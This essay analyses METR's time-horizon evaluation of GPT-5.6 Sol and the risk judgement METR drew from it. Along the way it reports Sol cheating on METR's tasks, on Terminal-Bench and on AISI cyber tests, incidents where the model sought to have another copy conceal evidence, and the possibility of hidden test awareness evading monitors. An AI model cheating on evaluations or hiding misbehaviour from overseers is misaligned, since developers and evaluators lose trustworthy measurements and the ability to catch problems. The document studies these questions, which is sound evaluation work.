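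Measuring how long people take to complete long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost a million dollars. At the same rates, 50 tasks of 270 hours would cost more than eight times as much, not counting failed attempts.

METR's estimated times can be off by a factor of four or more, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four hours or 64. METR models the typical error in one estimate as a factor of about 2.9. If these errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error in the average would be a factor of about 1.2 over 26 tasks, but still about 1.6 over the five or so tasks of 16 hours or more.

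Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error as large as the spread between people, which would put Sol's standard estimate anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours.

That is a serious error, but it is smaller than the factors of 6 and 24 between Sol's estimates. If every human time were 2.3 times too long, the three corrected estimates would be about 5, 31 and 117 hours, which still differ by the same factors.

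An error confined to the longest tasks could also change the gaps. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the scale is compressed at the long end, where Sol's estimates disagree. Conversely, as mentioned earlier, the longest recorded times may be the most likely to be overestimates. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, which METR took as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks did not explain the long horizons.

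But when METR added roughly as much random error to the task times as they already contained, Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. So I wouldn't put much weight on any particular correction.

### The November update

METR has since added new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. These tasks address the shortage of long tasks, but probably not the shortage of measured human completion times, since Newsroom America describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones.

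It is unclear whether METR retested Sol for this update or how it scored cheating runs, so the 27-hour figure can be compared with Sol's estimates only indirectly.

The comparison still makes the higher estimates look doubtful. The best public models in November were newer and stronger than Sol, so it would be odd for their horizons to be much shorter than Sol's were in June. The mismatch grows if each of Sol's estimates is projected forward over the roughly five months between the two reports, at one doubling every 3.6 months.

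| Sol's estimate in June | Same trend carried to 20 November |
|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | about 29 hours |
| 71 hours | about 180 hours |
| 270 hours | about 680 hours |

The first row is close to 27 hours, but this supports the 11.3-hour estimate less than it seems to, because the same calculation fails for Mythos Preview. Starting from that model's 16 hours in May, it gives about 55 hours by November, twice what METR found. Mythos Preview's true horizon may have been in the lower part of its interval, but the new tasks may also give shorter horizons than the old ones did.

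A change of tasks can shorten measured horizons. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, a factor of 2.4. METR attributed most such changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. If Sol's true horizon on the old tasks was 71 hours, and the November models were only as good as Sol, the new tasks would have to shorten horizons by a factor of 2.6, which is quite possible. If Sol's true horizon was 270 hours, the factor would be 10, which is much harder to believe. If the November models were as far ahead of Sol as the trend implies, the factors would be about 7 for 71 hours and 25 for 270 hours.

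If METR counted cheating runs as failures in November and the newer models also cheated a lot, 27 hours could understate what they can do without cheating, just as 11.3 hours may understate what Sol can do. If METR counted those runs as successes, the case against the higher estimates would be stronger, because even that rule would have given at most 27 hours.

Forecasts from before the test weakly support the same conclusion. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours and gave it a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. A 71-hour horizon in June would have passed 40 hours six months before the forecast's end date. By March, however, Cotra thought these forecasts were much too conservative.

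The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked. METR's update includes work that calls for more judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite. A time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, so the difference between the 71-hour and 27-hour estimates isn't necessarily an error.

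### The spread in months of progress

Since time horizons grow exponentially, the ratio between two of them can be converted into months of progress. Going from 11.3 hours to 71 is a 6.3-fold increase, or about 2.65 doublings, which takes about 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Going from 11.3 hours to more than 270 takes at least 4.6 doublings, or about 16.5 months.

If the trend stood at 11.3 hours in late June 2026, it would reach 71 hours around April 2027 and 270 hours around November 2027. Depending on how the cheating is scored, GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore either on trend, most of a year ahead of it, or well over a year ahead.

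These conversions depend on the doubling time. The 3.6 months is METR's latest figure, but METR obtained several others in January from different periods.

| Doubling time | 11.3 to 71 hours | 11.3 to 270 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 7.7 months | 13 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 9.5 months | 16.5 months |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 11 months | 20 months |
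| 196 days (models since 2019) | 17 months | 30 months |

The last row is mainly of historical interest because progress has been faster in recent years. In the other rows, the first gap is roughly eight to eleven months. Errors in the human times probably don't change this estimate much. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, and an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between them. A larger uncertainty is whether the trend means the same thing above 16 hours, since difficulty for AI may not keep rising evenly with human time beyond the longest tasks Nguyen and Fithian could study.

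The statistical uncertainty can also be converted into months of progress. METR's interval for Sol under its standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings, or almost 11 months. This is slightly more than the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview spans nearly 10 months. Even if every cheating run had been resolved in June, Sol's position relative to the trend would still have been uncertain by most of a year.

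## Why METR endorsed none of the numbers, and how it judged Sol instead

METR considered none of the three estimates a usable measurement. It instead judged Sol's risk from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol could not automate AI research. That conclusion is probably right, but the argument for it is much weaker than a good measurement would have been, and readers can't check all of it.

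### An estimate METR can stand behind

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". In late summer 2026, weeks after Sol's general release, METR's measurements page still didn't list the model. This is only weak evidence that METR withheld an estimate for Sol under this policy, because the page had added no models since 8 May and GPT-5.5 was missing too. METR also says it has limited capacity and skips some releases. Its June report, in which METR explicitly declined to endorse any of the figures, is better evidence.

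The width of the interval can't fully explain why METR endorsed none of Sol's numbers, because METR listed Claude Opus 4.6 with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which is wider than Sol's 5 to 40 under the standard rule. METR's David Rein warned readers about the Opus figure in a post quoted by Understanding AI: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR can reduce that kind of noise by adding tasks, but it still wouldn't know how Sol's cheating runs would have ended if Sol had kept to the rules.

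METR could have published a minimum, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview. Based on the bottom of Sol's standard interval, that minimum would have been 5 hours. This would have been defensible but nearly useless, because GPT-5.4 had already reached about 5.7 hours in April.

### The argument METR used instead

METR inferred from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art". It concluded from this that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules.

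OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or several months in which a generation of progress, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, takes about four weeks, a fifth as long as in 2024.

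OpenAI has to tighten security if a model reaches the High threshold, and halt further development if it reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI rated Sol below High, so by its own assessment the model was not close to Critical, the threshold METR's conclusion was about.

In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because it had measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend. For Sol, METR had no measurement it endorsed to check against the trend, so it relied on the trend itself.

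### What the trend and the benchmarks can rule out

METR would have seen the same trend in earlier models even if Sol had been the first to leap far ahead, so the trend can't show whether Sol did. It is still a sensible starting point, since ErnestScribbler found doubling times much more robust than individual horizons, but it doesn't favour 11.3 hours as clearly as one might expect.

If Opus 4.6, which METR added to its measurements in February, was on trend with its corrected horizon of 12 hours, then doubling times of 89 to 131 days would give the best model in late June a horizon of about 23 to 32 hours. Sol's standard estimate of 11.3 hours is a third to a half of that expected value, and the 71-hour estimate is two to three times as high as expected. Only the 270-hour estimate is far off, at 8 to 12 times the expected value. A 71-hour Sol would have been roughly three to seven months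 ahead of the trend, which is less than the gap between the 71-hour and 11.3-hour estimates.

The case against 71 hours therefore has to rest mainly on the benchmark scores, and METR doesn't say which scores it saw. OpenAI's headline result was on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 88.0%, a difference of less than one of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Sol reached 91.9% with a mode that hands work to several subagents.

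Those scores are consistent with METR's conclusion, but a much stronger model could also have produced them. The previous model already passes 88% of the test, which leaves little room for a better one to show its lead. jumploops considers the benchmark saturated, and OpenAI itself called Sol "a step function better than GPT-5.5", although Sol scored only 0.8 points higher.

Sol also cheated on Terminal-Bench in jumploops's tests, so OpenAI's scores may have the same problem as METR's. If OpenAI counted passes that Sol got by cheating, Sol's score without them would be lower, which would strengthen METR's conclusion. But if OpenAI scored cheating runs as zero, the benchmark could understate Sol's ability in the same way as the 11.3-hour estimate, and a leap in ability could go unnoticed.

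OpenAI's July system card has more informative tests of AI research, though METR may not have seen those results in June. One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of them. In another test, the model has five hours and one graphics chip to improve a small language model by further training. Sol beat GPT-5.5 again, but it often relied on a narrow set of strategies. This test scores an attempt as zero if an AI judge classifies it as cheating, so it has the same weakness as METR's standard rule.

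Outside OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Sol never finished a second simulation. These results are also an imperfect measure of research ability, because the tests covered cybersecurity and the institute saw Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples across its cyber evaluations.

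All of this evidence looks like a solid improvement over one predecessor, and none of it suggests a 24-fold jump. It is harder to say whether the evidence rules out a time horizon of 71 hours, because most of the comparisons are with GPT-5.5. METR had published no time horizon for that model, so Sol's lead over it can't be converted into hours.

### If 71 hours were right

A true horizon of 71 hours would contradict METR's claim about the state of the art, because it is above the upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 55 hours. METR based its risk conclusion on that claim, so the conclusion would need other support. METR also could not reuse its argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

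The risk conclusion would probably hold even if Sol's time horizon were 71 hours. A model with that horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a newcomer just under two weeks of work, and those tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Running an AI research programme means choosing which questions to pursue, coordinating with other people and noticing when a result is wrong. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is judged as a whole rather than by whether it passes a test.

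The drop may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios are for 80% success, so they don't carry over exactly to a 50% horizon. But if the gap were similar for Sol, 71 hours on METR's suite would correspond to about two hours of real research work, which would make Sol useful to a researcher but far from able to replace one.

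*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, criticises the Critical threshold as too late and impossible to measure. It proposes instead that OpenAI halt when a model's 50% time horizon, evaluated by an independent body, passes two months, or about 350 hours at forty hours a week. A 71-hour horizon would be about a fifth of that limit, and a 270-hour horizon would be more than three quarters of it. Because METR said only "beyond 270" for the success treatment, that estimate could even put Sol over the limit.

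The interval around the 71-hour estimate is a bigger problem than the estimate itself because it extends to 11,400 hours. The clean runs therefore could not satisfy anyone who required proof that Sol was below the two-month line. OpenAI has since applied a similar standard in cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a newer model. It had rated earlier models, including Sol, only High. METR said that it does "not believe" Sol met the self-improvement threshold, which is a weaker claim than ruling it out.

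### What OpenAI could have blocked

OpenAI's right to review and approve the report matters most for this risk judgement, because METR based the judgement partly on scores that OpenAI had shared. If METR had found something alarming in private data, OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing that conclusion, and readers might never have learned of it.

METR replies that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that it was free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had become public. It supports such arrangements as a way to try out third-party testing without the friction of formal oversight.

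The content of the report supports METR's account. A company using its veto to protect its image would hardly have approved a statement that its new flagship cheated more than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. However, this shows how OpenAI handled an embarrassing finding, which is a much easier test than a finding that might have stopped a launch. The more practical problem is that METR didn't list the benchmark scores it relied on, so outsiders can't repeat its reasoning.

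### Misbehaviour in plain sight

METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour, including its cheating, was fairly overt, and that OpenAI had detected incidents in its own use of the model and shared them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems, such as a model systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developer's goals. It credited OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI's openness about incidents, and the company's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

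This is reasonable evidence that the monitoring catches clumsy misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about careful misbehaviour, which it may still be missing. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It notes that OpenAI's incidents included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. It adds that a test before release can't settle the matter, since that would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

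Transformer objected that the evaluators might already be missing something. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol said it was being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have noticed less often that it was being tested, or it may have noticed just as often and not said so, in which case its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them.

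Other results make the second explanation somewhat less likely, though they don't exclude it. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning and saw substantial awareness of the test environment in it, so Sol was not hiding that awareness there. Apollo found that Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of one test in about 70% of samples. The AI Security Institute estimated that Sol's time horizon on maths problems was only 3.6 minutes without written reasoning, so a long and careful deception would probably require written reasoning that evaluators can read.

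A more direct way to test the monitoring is to attack it and see what gets through. METR lists such a study of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring among its publications. The reassurance in the Sol report, however, rested on the incidents OpenAI had caught, and the number it missed is unknown.

### Which numbers readers saw

None of these accounts gives the intervals for both the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates, so few readers would have learned how uncertain each one was.

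| Account | Estimates given | Interval given |
|---|---|---|
| Buntz | 11.3, 71, beyond 270 | for 71 only |
| eWeek | 11.3, 71, beyond 270 | for 11.3 only |
| Transformer | 11.3, beyond 270 | none |
| The Decoder | 11.3, beyond 270 | none |
| OpenAI's system card | none | none |

Printing only the two extremes makes the problem look like a choice between strict and lenient marking. Readers don't learn that an evaluator could reject both rules, use only the clean runs, and still get an estimate several times the standard one. eWeek includes the 71-hour estimate and calls it highly uncertain, but omits the interval, so a reader might take the estimate for a sensible compromise. Buntz gives the range, 13 to 11,400 hours, which makes that mistake much harder to make.

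All five accounts report that METR didn't trust the result, but two of them still rank Sol against other models using a number METR declined to endorse. The Decoder compares Sol with Mythos Preview under the heading "Messy data, but Mythos still leads". That ranking holds only if Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, and even then the two models' intervals overlap heavily. Transformer ranks Sol level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, using only the standard figure.

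OpenAI's summary in the system card reports the unusually high cheating rate and METR's conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it leaves out all three estimates. Readers would learn that the measurement had failed, but not that one way of scoring the same runs gave a result more than 20 times as high as another.
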